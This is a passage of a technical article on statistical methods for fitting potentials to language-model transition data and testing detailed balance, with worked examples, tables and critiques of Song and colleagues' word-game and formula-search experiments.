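| PROBLEM | 4.88 | 0.83 |
| DISCIPLINE | 6.79 | 2.74 |
| TURKEY, BUZZY | infinite | infinite |

Every finite value except the reference drops by 4.05, which is ln(3,542/62). The step from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE is 114 times as likely as its reverse in the first version and twice as likely in the second.

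This is an instance of a general rule. Suppose we multiply all the probabilities of leaving each state f for another state by a positive number c(f), so that T′(g←f) = c(f) T(g←f). If V is a potential for T, then

ln[T′(g←f)/T′(f←g)] = V(f) − V(g) + ln c(f) − ln c(g).

So V′(f) = V(f) + ln c(f) is a potential for T′. The loop condition shows the same thing another way. A path round a loop leaves each state once whichever direction it takes, so both products gain the same factors. Rescaling by source state therefore cannot create or destroy detailed balance, but it can change the potential as much as one likes. (If detailed balance fails, the fitted values need not shift by exactly ln c(f), because the rescaling also changes how much each pair counts in the compromise.)

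The two versions of the Claude table describe different chains. If failures count, a failed attempt uses up a turn and leaves the word unchanged. A chain with these probabilities would spend 98.3% of its turns at ATTITUDE. If failures do not count, the chain includes only valid moves to a new word. It goes from ATTITUDE to another word and straight back, so it spends exactly half its turns at ATTITUDE. The potential therefore describes where the process spends its time if failures count, and which words it passes through when it moves if they do not.

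Repetitions raise the same issue even when they are valid answers. The action leaves out steps from a state to itself because their contribution does not depend on V. But counting them in N₀(f) lowers the probability of every other transition from f. Leaving them out raises V(f) by −ln(1 − r), where r is the share of repetitions in N₀(f). If a state repeats itself 90% of the time, the increase is 2.30 nats.

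Song and colleagues treat repetitions and failures differently in different experiments. For GPT-5 Nano and IdeaSearchFitter, where they report almost no failures, they drop repetitions and divide by the number of moves to other states. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they count repetitions as failures and keep them in the denominator. Each choice is legitimate, but the depths of the resulting potentials can't be compared between models unless the same rule is used for both.

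### How precise are the fitted values?

Song and colleagues estimate the errors in V by bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment. For the word game, one would draw N₀(f) answers for each prompt f, at random and with replacement, from the answers the model gave to f, then recount the transitions and refit V. After many repetitions, the spread of the fitted values of V estimates their sampling error.

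For the Claude table, a rough formula gives nearly the same result. The standard error of the logarithm of a small count n is about 1/√n, so V(PERSONAL) is uncertain by about 0.18 and V(DISCIPLINE) by about 0.5. Because the move from ATTITUDE to DISCIPLINE was counted only four times, it would be missing from about one bootstrap resample in 55, and the fitted value would then be infinite.

The bootstrap can't show the uncertainty in a count of zero, because every resample also has zero. It is better to put an upper bound on the probability. If a transition has not happened in n attempts, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The model did not go from ATTITUDE to BUZZY in 3,542 attempts, so the probability of that transition is below about 0.00085, while the probability of the reverse transition is 0.58. If a potential exists, BUZZY is therefore at least 6.5 nats above ATTITUDE.

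Song and colleagues suggest that BUZZY's value is probably well above 10, which they regard as the limit of accurate measurement. The direct comparison does not support this, but an indirect comparison through TURKEY does. The same reasoning puts BUZZY at least 6.1 above TURKEY and TURKEY at least 7.1 above ATTITUDE, so BUZZY would be at least about 13 above ATTITUDE. However, adding the two differences assumes that heights are consistent between routes, which is the property in question.

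A larger problem is that the action does not account for how many samples each probability is based on. The probabilities are already normalised, so each source state carries the same weight whether the model was prompted with it twice or 3,500 times. Near the minimum, the penalty for misfitting a two-way pair is proportional to √[T(g←f) T(f←g)]. Suppose the model was prompted twice with each of two states, and each led to the other once, so both probabilities are 0.5. Suppose it was also prompted 10,000 times with each of two other states, and each led to the other 100 times, so both probabilities are 0.01. The second pair's log ratio has a sampling variance roughly 50 times smaller, yet the action gives the first pair 50 times the weight.

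Song and colleagues reduce this problem by discarding the outgoing transitions of states sampled only once. Multiplying each source state's terms by its number of samples would not fix it, because this rescaling by source state would add ln N₀(f) to the potential.

Sparse data can also exaggerate differences in V. In the GPT-5 Nano data, 8,805 pairs of words have transitions in one direction only. Each such pair contributes a single term to the action, which always shrinks as the two values move further apart. Only the pair's connections to other states limit the difference. Most of these one-way transitions occurred just once, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the fit may overestimate the differences for such pairs.

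### Wins and losses

Another way to fit V is to treat each transition as a match. When the model goes from f to g, g has beaten f. The usual model for ranking players from such results is the Bradley–Terry model, which Selby (2024), in *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model*, writes as

ln[odds that i beats j] = μ_i − μ_j,

where μ is a player's ability. With μ = −V, this is the definition of a potential. The ratio of the two transition probabilities takes the place of the odds of winning.

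Fitting the model by maximum likelihood means choosing the abilities that make the observed results most probable. This amounts to minimising the logistic loss, a sum over matches of ln[1 + exp(−(V(f) − V(g)))]. Song and colleagues try this loss with transition probabilities in place of numbers of wins, and report that the results are basically consistent with those from the action. They also give a condition on the loss function that ensures detailed balance always solves the fitting equations, and both functions meet it.

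The action penalizes steps that go far uphill more heavily than the logistic loss does. A step that climbs 10 nats contributes about 148 times its probability to the action but only about 10 times to the logistic loss, so a few unexpected climbs distort the logistic fit less. *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) explains that the Bradley–Terry likelihood has no maximum unless a chain of results connects every player to every other in both directions, a requirement the action shares. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) states that this likelihood is concave, so the logistic fit, like the action, has a single optimum.

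One can also fit the Bradley–Terry model to raw counts, so that a state sampled 3,000 times has more influence than a state sampled twice. By the rescaling rule, this fit gives V(f) + ln N₀(f) if detailed balance holds, and subtracting ln N₀(f) recovers V. Without this correction, a word would seem to have a high potential just because the researchers had used it as a prompt more often.

### Maximum likelihood for reversible chains

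Subtracting ln N₀(f) turns out to be more than a convenient correction. Trendelkamp-Schroer and colleagues look for the most probable reversible chain given a table of counts. With no constraint, the answer is just N(g←f)/N₀(f). If the chain has to satisfy detailed balance, the best estimate becomes

T(g←f) = [N(g←f) + N(f←g)] π(g) / [N₀(f) π(g) + N₀(g) π(f)],

where π is unknown and a computer finds it by repeated substitution, starting from a guess. Here N₀ includes any turns on which the state stayed the same.

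Since the probabilities from each state must add up to 1, we can rearrange this formula to give

Σ N(g←f) = Σ [N(g←f) + N(f←g)] × s(g)/[s(g) + s(f)], with s(f) = π(f)/N₀(f),

where both sums run over the states g other than f. This is the Bradley–Terry condition that the number of defeats f suffered equals the number expected from the players' strengths s. So fitting the Bradley–Terry model to raw counts and subtracting ln N₀(f) gives exactly the maximum-likelihood potential. If every state served as the prompt equally often, the logistic loss with transition probabilities gives it too. This makes the raw-count version a natural choice for uneven data, and it uses the same counts that Song and colleagues already collect.

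Imposing detailed balance makes an estimate less noisy when the assumption is true. Trendelkamp-Schroer and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of a reversible three-state chain, each 20 steps long, and estimated an eigenvalue that governs how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. The true value was 0.18. The estimates averaged 0.18 with a spread of 0.04 when detailed balance was imposed, and 0.07 with a spread of 0.21 when it was not.

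For molecules at thermal equilibrium, physics justifies assuming detailed balance because the governing equations are reversible. Nothing comparable guarantees it for language models, and an estimate constrained to satisfy detailed balance will do so even if the model does not.

Trendelkamp-Schroer and colleagues also warn against making the table symmetric by counting every transition once in each direction. This produces a reversible chain, but it can introduce a large bias. In the word game, the result would depend heavily on how often the researchers chose each prompt. The method would also count the 3,500 transitions from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE as transitions from ATTITUDE to PERSONAL, a move the model made only 31 times.

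### The stationary distribution and PageRank

Since V equals −ln π under detailed balance, one could also estimate V by computing π from the transition probabilities and taking the negative logarithm. Song and colleagues do this with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the share of time a reader would spend on each while following links at random and sometimes jumping to a random page. In Song and colleagues' version, a jump happens on 1% of steps.

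The jumps make every state reachable, but they alter the chain, and Selby notes that they destroy its reversibility. They also cap the potential. With 645 words, the jumps alone make the chain spend at least 0.01/645 of its time at each word, so the potential, −ln π, cannot exceed about 11.1.

This potential and the one from the action have a binned correlation of 0.97, so the two methods put the words in much the same order. But a correlation does not depend on scale, and the line of best fit has a slope of 1.30, not the 1 expected if the potentials were equal. A change of 1 nat in one potential corresponds to a change of about 1.3 nats in the other, so the odds change by a factor of 2.7 in one and 3.7 in the other. Deviations from detailed balance, sampling noise and the random jumps could all contribute to this difference, and the comparison does not separate them. The difference in scale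 matters little for ranking the words, but it affects predictions of transition ratios.

PageRank is also closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. Selby proves that if there are no random jumps and the results fit the model perfectly, dividing each player's PageRank by their number of defeats gives their Bradley–Terry strength. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) has two examples, each with three players of strengths 4, 2 and 1. Plain PageRank puts the weakest player last in one example and first in the other, while the divided version gives 4, 2 and 1 in both. For a language model, the number of defeats corresponds to the number of transitions out of a state, which is the same source-state factor as before.

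All these methods agree when the probabilities are exact and satisfy detailed balance. Doubling the probability of going from A to C, from 0.08 to 0.16, in the reversible chain with states A, B and C breaks detailed balance. C is then 0.22 above A when calculated from the direct transitions between them, but still 0.92 above A when calculated through B, so no potential can fit both.

| Method | V(B) − V(A) | V(C) − V(A) |
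|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Logistic loss | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| −ln π, without random jumps | 0.31 | 0.41 |

Every method returns a definite answer, and the answers are close. The failure appears only when we compare the fitted differences with the measured log ratios. For example, B is 0.29 above A in the fit, but 0.51 above A when measured from the transitions between them.

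## How can one test whether transitions fit a potential?

A fitting method returns values of V even for the circulating three-state chain, which has no potential. Systems that circulate can also have much more detailed landscapes. *Funneled Potential and Flux Landscapes Dictate the Stabilities of both the States* (Luo, Xu and Wang, 2017) gives −ln π for all 1,024 states of a model of cell division in fission yeast, which moves around a loop of states in a preferred direction.

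Popowski, Schramma and colleagues (2026), in *Cage Breaking Far from Equilibrium*, simulated three self-propelled discs in a round enclosure and built a landscape from how often each arrangement occurred. After fitting two constants for each level of self-propulsion, they could use the height of a barrier in the landscape to calculate how long the discs took to swap places. This worked even where self-propulsion was strong enough to break detailed balance, so a fitted potential can be useful without being evidence of detailed balance. That evidence has to come from loops, where assuming a potential gives a prediction that can turn out wrong.

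### Adding up the steps round a loop

For three states, the loop condition says that a single number, the loop sum, is zero:

D = ln[T(B←A) T(C←B) T(A←C)] − ln[T(C←A) T(B←C) T(A←B)].

If D is positive, the chain favours the direction from A to B to C. Each transition probability is a count N divided by N₀, the number of times the model saw the starting state. Both directions leave each state once, so the N₀s cancel and the six counts are enough:

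D = ln[N(B←A) N(C←B) N(A←C)] − ln[N(C←A) N(B←C) N(A←B)].

Counting or leaving out failures and repetitions therefore makes no difference to D.

The logarithm of a count N has a variance of about 1/N, so the variance of D is about the sum of 1/N over the six counts, or 6/n if each count is near n. In the table, the third column gives the value that a reversible chain's estimated loop sum exceeds one time in 20. A test with that threshold detects a true loop sum of the size in the last column 80% of the time.

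| Observations of each step | Standard deviation of D | Threshold | Detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

With ten observations per step, a loop in which every step is twice as likely as its reverse has a D of 2.1, and the test would miss it about one time in four. With two observations per step, every step would have to be five times as likely as its reverse for the test to detect the loop 80% of the time, though the approximation is rough for such small counts. In the circulating chain, each step is three times as likely as its reverse, which gives a D of 3.30. If each forward step appeared three times and each reverse step once, the standard deviation would be 2, so the result would not be significant.

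Vastola and Rajan call detailed balance a null hypothesis, the assumption that a test tries to reject. If a test fails to reject it, the chain may still have circulation that the test was too weak to detect. Loop sums that are all "consistent with zero" are strong evidence for detailed balance only if their errors are small.

Researchers who can choose the prompts can measure a few loops precisely. Detecting a loop sum of 0.5, where the two products differ by a factor of 1.65, takes about 190 observations of each step. A step with a probability of 1% therefore requires about 19,000 prompts with its starting state.

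Sparse data also bias the choice of loops. D is finite only if all six counts are above zero, and strongly circulating loops often have a zero count. Suppose we expect to see each forward step ten times and each reverse step 0.5 times. The true loop sum is 9.0, but all three reverse steps appear in only 6% of such datasets, so the loop drops out of the test in the other 94%.

Zero counts can still be strong evidence against a potential. Suppose each step from A to B to C and back to A has probability 0.3, and none of the reverse steps happens in 1,000 attempts. Each reverse probability is below about 0.003 (with 95% confidence), so each log ratio is at least 4.6 and the loop sum is at least 13.8. Zero counts give a lower bound on the sum only if all the one-way steps point the same way round the loop. If two point in opposite directions, one log ratio has only a lower bound and the other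 only an upper bound, so the sum could take any value.

### How many tests do the data contain?

Draw each state as a point and join two points if the data contain transitions between them in both directions. If this graph has no loops, some potential always fits. A connected graph without loops has one line fewer than it has points, and each further line closes one new loop. The number of independent loops is therefore

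L = two-way pairs − states + connected parts.

A dataset with 100 states in one connected part and 120 two-way pairs has 21 independent loops. Fitting V uses 99 of the 120 log ratios, leaving 21 to test it.

Most loops are usually combinations of others. If five states are all connected to one another, they form 37 loops, of which only six are independent. Cruz de la Rosa and Guerrero-Poblete (2026), in *Reducing Kolmogorov's Reversibility Criterion Via a Basis for the Interaction Graph Kernel*, prove that, under certain assumptions, checking one set of independent loops is enough. *Conservative deterministic Markov models in mathematical biology* (2026) recommends the same shortcut.

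Counting triangles can overstate or understate the evidence. The five connected states have ten triangles, but the ten loop sums provide only six independent tests. Four states joined in a square have one loop but no triangles, so a search for triangles would miss any circulation around the loop. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which every triangle is consistent but a loop of six is not. Checking every triangle is sufficient when the data include every pair of states.

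### Separating a potential from a circulation

Jiang and colleagues' method, HodgeRank, measures how much of the data a potential can explain. They designed it to rank things such as films from incomplete ratings, but also apply it to exchange rates. If every good has a price, trading one good for a second, the second for a third and the third for the first leaves a trader with what they started with. If the trader makes a profit, no set of prices can explain all the rates. Taking logarithms turns the prices into potentials and the profit into the sum around the loop.

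The method uses least squares to find the V whose differences are closest to the measured log ratios. The residuals are purely cyclic, meaning that the total flowing into each state equals the total flowing out. *The Network HHD* (2020) proves that every set of log ratios splits into these two parts in exactly one way, and uses the size of the cyclic part to measure inconsistency.

For example, doubling the A-to-C transition probability in the reversible chain to 0.16 makes the loop sum −ln 2, or about −0.693. With equal weights, least squares assigns a third of this sum to each step as the cyclic part.

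| Step | Measured log ratio | Explained by a potential | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −0.511 | −0.280 | −0.231 |
| B to C | −0.405 | −0.174 | −0.231 |
| C to A | 0.223 | 0.454 | −0.231 |
| Sum round the loop | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

In the middle column, B is 0.28 above A and C is 0.45 above A, close to the 0.29 and 0.42 from the action. The squares of the measured ratios add up to 0.475. The potential accounts for 0.315 of this, or 66%, and the cyclic part accounts for the other 0.160. A potential would account for 100% of the sum for the original reversible chain and none of it for the circulating one.

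Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They also divide the remainder into circulation round triangles and circulation round longer loops. They suggest that if most of the circulation is round triangles, a ranking may be wrong about items that are close together but right about items that are far apart. For example, gourmets might have circular preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but agree that the second group is better than the first. Similarly, a potential could correctly separate common answers from rare ones but misorder the answers within each group.

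Sampling noise also produces a cyclic remainder, so the test is whether the remainder is larger than noise alone would produce. One can fit V by least squares, dividing each squared remainder by the variance of its log ratio, which is about 1/N(g←f) + 1/N(f←g). If detailed balance holds and the counts are not too small, the sum of these weighted squares follows a chi-squared distribution with mean L, the number of independent loops. A much larger sum is evidence of circulation.

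This total should be divided by the number of loops, not the number of pairs. In the example with 100 states and 120 pairs, noise alone gives a total of about 21. Dividing by the 120 pairs gives 0.18, which looks like an extraordinarily good fit, but dividing by the 21 loops gives about 1, as expected from noise. A value of 1 means only that the remainder is no larger than the noise, so very noisy data can still hide a large circulation.

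### Correlations and held-out pairs

A simpler check is to plot the measured log ratios against the fitted differences in V and calculate the correlation. This check fits and tests V on the same data, which inflates the correlation when V has nearly as many free values as there are pairs.

Richland and Strang (2024), in *Shared-Endpoint Correlations and Hierarchy in Random Flows on Graphs*, give a formula that shows by how much. If the log ratios are independent random numbers with no order behind them, the share of their squared size that a potential explains is, on average,

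(states − 1) / pairs

for a connected graph. The correlation is about the square root of this share, provided that the plot includes each pair in both directions. With 100 states and 120 pairs, pure noise gives a share of 82% and a correlation of about 0.91. With 1,000 pairs the correlation falls to about 0.31, and with all 4,950 possible pairs it is about 0.14. On a triangle, the average share is two thirds, so the 66% in the worked example is no better than noise would give.

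These figures are for least squares. Minimising the action gives somewhat different ones, partly because pairs with transitions in only one direction also affect V. The best way to measure the inflation in a particular dataset is to randomise the transitions, refit V and recalculate the correlation. In a chain that really is reversible, sampling noise lowers the correlation because it scatters the measured ratios. Simulating a reversible chain with the same number of prompts shows how high the correlation could be. Song and colleagues use both kinds of control.

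Beating a randomised control rules out only the complete absence of order. Richland and Strang call success against such a "strawman" necessary "but far from sufficient" for a more specific claim. In their formula, ρ is the correlation between the log ratios of pairs that share a state, and it runs from 0 for independent numbers to ½ for a perfect potential. With 100 states, 1,000 pairs and ρ = ¼, the fit has a correlation of about 0.74, compared with 0.31 for pure noise, but 45% of the squared size of the log ratios is still cyclic.

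A stricter test is to leave out a two-way pair, fit V to the remaining data and predict the missing log ratio. The pair has to be part of a loop, so that the remaining data still connect its two states. For example, if we leave out the transitions between A and C in the chain from the table, the route through B predicts that C is 0.92 above A, but the direct measurement is 0.22. The error is 0.69, the full loop sum, whereas the least-squares fit to all three pairs was wrong by only 0.23. When the three pairs in a loop have equal weights, fitting them together always spreads the loop sum evenly, so the error on each pair is only a third of it.

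A held-out test also needs a baseline, and a natural one is to use no potential and predict that every log ratio is zero. This prediction is off by 0.22 for A and C, which is a smaller error than the potential's. The baseline also does better when either of the other two pairs is left out.

Researchers have to hold out whole pairs of states, with the transitions in both directions. If they instead hold out half of the observations of every pair, the potential will be fitted to data from the same pairs it is tested on. A graph without loops would then pass the test for any chain, apart from sampling noise. This kind of split tests whether the measurements are repeatable, but not whether different routes between two states agree.

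### Entropy production from counts

Loop tests examine individual loops, while entropy production measures irreversibility in the chain as a whole. Write P(f→g) = π(f)T(g←f) for the share of all steps that go from f to g. The entropy production per step is

Σ P(f→g) ln[P(f→g)/P(g→f)],

summed over all ordered pairs of different states.

Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues (2021), in *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain*, applied this formula to brain scans of 590 healthy adults. Each person was scanned at rest and during seven tasks, and each scan recorded activity in 100 regions. There were far too many possible patterns of activity to count transitions between them, so the researchers grouped similar patterns into eight states, the largest number for which every possible transition occurred at least once in every task.

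The brain produced entropy in all eight conditions. The rate was about 20 times higher during a movement task than at rest, and twice as high in a difficult version of a memory task as in an easy version that required the same number of physical responses. Lynn and colleagues checked that the share of time spent in each state was not changing, since a system that is still settling can have net flows even if it satisfies detailed balance.

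A count-based estimate of entropy production is almost always above zero, even for a reversible chain. Chance makes the flows in the two directions differ slightly, and every difference adds to the estimate, whichever flow is larger. When each transition appears at least several times, the estimate for a reversible chain averages about 2L/N nats per step, where L is the number of independent loops and N is now the total number of turns. With 20 states, all connected to each other, L is 171, so the average is about 0.03 nats per step for 10,000 turns. For 2,000 turns it is about 0.17, not far below the circulating chain's true value of 0.22.

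Lynn and colleagues therefore compared their estimates with a noise floor, which they calculated by drawing individual time points at random to destroy their order. The estimates were significantly above this floor in every condition. The researchers also used the same number of measurements per person for every task, because the bias depends on the amount of data. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) explains that such a comparison can show that irreversibility is significant but does not remove the bias from the estimate. Removing it requires estimating the value for infinite data. Since the bias is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of data points, one way is to repeat the calculation on smaller samples, plot the results against 1/N and extend the line to 1/N = 0.

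When researchers choose the prompts, they need to make two adjustments. First, they need to calculate π from the transition probabilities instead of using raw counts as P. If each state of the reversible chain with states A, B and C served as the prompt equally often, the raw counts would give an entropy production of 0.057 nats per step, although the true value is zero. More data would not correct this error. Second, they need a suitable noise floor. Fitting a reversible chain to the data by maximum likelihood and simulating it with the same number of prompts for each state is better than shuffling the order of answers. Shuffling changes the amount of noise because it spreads transitions over pairs that the model rarely or never connects.

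If a transition appears in only one direction, the estimate is infinite. *Entropy production and Kullback-Leibler divergence between stationary trajectories of discrete systems* (2012) describes one remedy, biasing the estimated probabilities so that all are positive. With small counts, the result depends on the size of the adjustment. For counts of 3 and 0, adding 0.5 to each gives a log ratio of 1.9, while adding 0.1 gives 3.4. Merging states until every transition appears, as Lynn and colleagues did, avoids choosing an adjustment but can hide circulation.

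Estimates also depend heavily on the method. Fu, Dobson and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to the speed and engine revolutions of a Subaru in *In-vivo entropy production of A. subaru*, an April Fools' paper with real data. They used 134,600 time points from about five and a half hours of recording. All six methods detected irreversibility, but their estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.8 bits per second. The method that counts transitions between groups of similar readings gave 0.03. A single figure is therefore hard to interpret, and comparisons between systems are safest when the method, the number of states and the amount of data are the same.

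Entropy production can be low even when a potential doesn't fit every pair, because the formula weights each transition by how often the chain makes it in the long run. A strong circulation among rarely visited states therefore adds almost nothing to the total. Loop sums and held-out pairs can reveal such a circulation if researchers prompt the model with those states often enough.

### Is the process Markov?

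All these tests use the probabilities of single steps. If the next state also depends on states before the current one, these probabilities are averages over different histories and may not describe a longer run. Such dependence can arise when an agent keeps notes or a researcher merges paraphrases into one state.

The standard check is to compare two-step transitions with what single steps predict. For a Markov chain, the probability of being at g two steps after f is

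Σ_h T(g←h) T(h←f),

which is the corresponding entry of the matrix T multiplied by itself. *Machine Learning in Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecular Systems* (2022) describes the general version, the Chapman–Kolmogorov test, which compares transitions over k steps with the kth power of T. The test does not assume detailed balance, and *Identification of kinetic order parameters for non-equilibrium dynamics* (2018) sets out a version for systems that may be irreversible.

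The circulating chain with B and C merged fails this test. Judging by single steps, a chain at A stays there with probability 0.6, and the merged state returns to A with probability 0.2. The predicted probability of being at A two steps later is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. The true probability is 0.42, because the chain is less likely to return if it has just left. Detecting this difference 80% of the time takes about 4,800 two-step runs from A. Looking only at cases in which the chain has just left A needs less data. The probability of returning is then 0.15 instead of 0.2, and about 470 departures are enough.

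The data for this test have to come from consecutive turns of the process as it normally runs, including any notes it carries forward. If researchers restart the model with only the last answer, the chain passes automatically.

The usual chi-squared test of whether states before the current one affect the next is accurate only for large samples. *Exact test for Markov order* (2013) instead compares the observed sequence with other sequences that have the same start, end and counts of each single-step transition. If the process is Markov, all of these sequences are equally likely, so the comparison is valid for a sample of any size.

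When a process fails the test, researchers can enlarge the state, as Vastola and Rajan recommend, or keep the states as they are and estimate irreversibility from longer sequences. *Thermodynamic inference from noisy single-molecule time series* (2026) applied the second approach to a simulated eight-state system with errors in the recorded state. The estimate from single steps was significantly too low, and it fell towards zero as errors became more common or the time between records increased.

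Both remedies need more data. Eight states give 64 sequences of two states, 512 of three and 4,096 of four. If each of eight answers can come with three different sets of notes, the number of states rises to 24 and the number of pairs of different states rises from 28 to 276. The same number of prompts gives far fewer observations of each step, so every loop sum becomes less precise.

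## What have experiments on language models found, and how strong is the evidence?

Almost all of the experimental evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who fitted potentials to the word game and to a search for formulas, and later added smaller tasks and controls. The fitted potentials match the measured log ratios better than they would if the transitions had no order. But few of the transitions belong to loops that could contradict a potential, and the model made many of those transitions only a few times.

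### The word game

Song and colleagues had each of three models make 20,000 attempts at the word game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached five different words, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 13, and GPT-5 Nano reached 645.

Claude's results can't count as evidence for detailed balance, because its words form a star around ATTITUDE, with no loops. Song and colleagues nearly acknowledge this when they write that the potential here is "almost self-consistently derived" from the detailed balance condition. The results do show that Claude's transitions are very lopsided.

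Gemini's results add little more evidence. Song and colleagues set the potential of ATTITUDE to zero and put DISCIPLINE at 0.6, BLISSFUL at 4.9, EXCELLENT at 5.3 and CONGRESS at 5.5. They gave the other words infinite values. The five words with finite values form at most ten pairs and six independent loops, and they form that many only if the model moved in both directions between every two of them.

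This leaves GPT-5 Nano, a small model whose outputs varied enough to produce many loops. Song and colleagues judge its transitions to be consistent with detailed balance, though they find systematic deviations at higher values of the potential.

Sparse sampling would produce deviations there even if the model were perfectly reversible. GPT-5 Nano received each word about 31 times on average, so the smallest nonzero probability that could be measured for a step from a typical word was about 1/31. The largest measurable ratio between the probabilities of a step and its reverse was therefore about 30, or 3.4 nats. If the true ratio is 6 nats, the reverse step will usually be missing from the data, and if it does appear, the measured ratio will be much too small.

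### The search for formulas

The larger experiment used IdeaSearchFitter, the program that asks language models for formulas, to fit measurements from a benchmark dataset called nikuradse_2. The dataset is named after Johann Nikuradse, who studied the flow of water through rough pipes in the 1930s. Song and colleagues ran the program ten times, with one formula shown in each prompt so that a single formula could serve as the state. They also turned on an option that makes the prompts richer, to test whether the pattern would hold in something closer to a working system.

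The fitted differences in V correlated at 0.92 with the measured log ratios for pairs of formulas with transitions in both directions. This is the paper's best result, and it comes from a practical task with thousands of states.

A correlation of 0.92 means a straight line accounts for about 85% of the variance in the log ratios. The other 15% could come from sampling noise, circulation or both.

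### How many pairs can test the claim?

From the published totals, we can calculate the number of two-way pairs, which are the data that bear directly on detailed balance. Each two-way pair contributes two distinct transitions and each one-way pair contributes one, so the number of two-way pairs is half the difference between the number of distinct transitions and the number of one-way pairs.

| | GPT-5 Nano, words | IdeaSearchFitter, formulas |
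|---|---|---|
| Transitions recorded | 19,968 | 50,228 |
| States | 645 | 7,484 |
| States sampled more than once | 620 | 2,551 |
| Different transitions | 9,473 | 21,697 |
| One-way pairs | 8,805 | 18,935 |
| Two-way pairs | 334 | 1,381 |
| Two-way pairs as a share of connected pairs | 3.7% | 6.8% |

Testing detailed balance requires the ratio of forward to reverse transition probabilities, which can be calculated for only about 7% of the connected pairs of formulas. The correlation of 0.92 describes only those pairs. The low share is not evidence against detailed balance, because the reverse of a rare step will usually be missing from sparse data.

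Even these pairs do not all test whether a potential exists, because fitting V uses up some of them. If the 1,381 two-way pairs joined 1,000 formulas into one connected part, there would be 382 independent loops. A least-squares fit to pure noise would then have a correlation of about 0.85, by Richland and Strang's formula for random log ratios. If the same pairs joined only 300 formulas, there would be 1,082 loops and the correlation for noise would be about 0.47. The totals do not determine which case is closer, so a correlation means little without a control that has the same number of states and pairs.

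### One-way pairs

Song and colleagues also tried to use the one-way pairs. Suppose a model moved from g to f on some of its N₀(g) turns at g, but never moved from f to g in N₀(f) attempts. The unseen probability is probably no more than about 1/N₀(f). So if a potential exists, V(g) − V(f) should be at least about

ln[N₀(f) × N(f←g) / N₀(g)].

They plotted 500 such pairs from each experiment and found that most of them satisfied the inequality. They take this as further support.

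It is weak support, because most of these one-way transitions occurred only once. If both states came up 31 times and the model made the move once, the bound is ln 1 = 0, so the inequality requires only that g is no lower than f. Even this can easily fail by chance, because when two states differ by 1 nat and the data contain a single move between them, that move goes uphill 27% of the time.

The fitting procedure also favours the inequality, because it pushes the values of a one-way pair apart in the direction that the inequality requires.

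The check could still have failed if the data had contained many strong one-way loops. If a model often went from A to B to C and back to A, and almost never the other way, the potential would have to be higher at A than at B, higher at B than at C, and higher at C than at A, which is impossible. The result is therefore some evidence against widespread, strong loops of this kind. It provides little evidence about weaker loops, or about one-way moves that never form a loop.

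### Controls and added tasks

The revised paper applies the correlation test to more tasks and compares the results with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the correlation that Song and colleagues found after randomly rewiring the transition graph and refitting V. The ceiling is the correlation for a simulated reversible chain with equally sparse sampling.

They also tested two random agents for comparison.

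| States | Correlation | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful states, highest (formulas) | 0.92 | 85% |
| Meaningful states, lowest | 0.58 | 34% |
| Random agent, higher | 0.43 | 18% |
| Random agent, lower | 0.37 | 14% |

The gap in correlation between the two groups is one of the better arguments for the claim. Fitting V to sparse data seems unlikely to explain the formula search's high correlation, because the random agents should then have had high correlations too, and theirs were much lower. The comparison would be exact only if the random agents had a similar pattern of connections.

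The lower end of the range is less convincing, because a correlation of 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the variance unexplained by a linear fit. The only way to tell how much of that could be noise is to compare the correlation with its ceiling. Where a task's correlation is well below its ceiling, the potential is at best a rough summary.

One of the added tasks has only 15 pairs to test, and another has only 7. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for the lowest and highest correlations and one in between. The calculation treats the pairs as independent.

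| Correlation | Interval with 15 pairs | Interval with 7 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.10 to 0.84 | −0.31 to 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 0.39 to 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.96 |
| 0.92 | 0.77 to 0.97 | 0.54 to 0.99 |

With seven pairs, a correlation has to be above about 0.75 before the interval excludes zero.

A correlation of zero is also too low a baseline, because V was fitted to the same pairs. Seven pairs need at least five states. With five states, four of the values of V are free to vary, so a least-squares fit to pure noise explains on average at least four sevenths of the sum of the squared log ratios, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76. Fifteen pairs need at least six states, which gives a correlation of about 0.58. Minimising the action gives somewhat different figures, since one-way pairs also affect V. Still, neither task can provide much evidence for detailed balance.

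### A high correlation with a circulation inside

Suppose a model has six answers, with A, B and C in the first group and X, Y and Z in the second. A step from any answer in the second group to any answer in the first is 20 times as likely as the step back. Within each group the answers form a ring, and each step in one direction around it is three times as likely as its reverse, as in the circulating three-state chain.

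The best-fitting potential places X, Y and Z 3.00 nats above A, B and C and gives the answers within each group the same value. It fits the nine pairs between the groups perfectly but explains none of the differences in the six pairs within them. The differences between the groups are much larger than those within them, so the correlation is still 0.96. That is higher than any correlation Song and colleagues report, yet all 20 triangles in this chain violate the loop condition.

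This chain would easily pass the floor control, because rewiring it removes the difference between the groups along with everything else, and the correlation for pure noise with six states and 15 pairs is about 0.58. Passing the control shows that the transitions have some overall direction, but not that the circulation around loops is small.

A fairer baseline would swap the forward and reverse counts of each two-way pair at random. This would keep the same states, pairs and loops but remove any consistent order. It would give a more accurate estimate of how much the fitting procedure inflates the correlation, although the six-answer chain would also pass this test.

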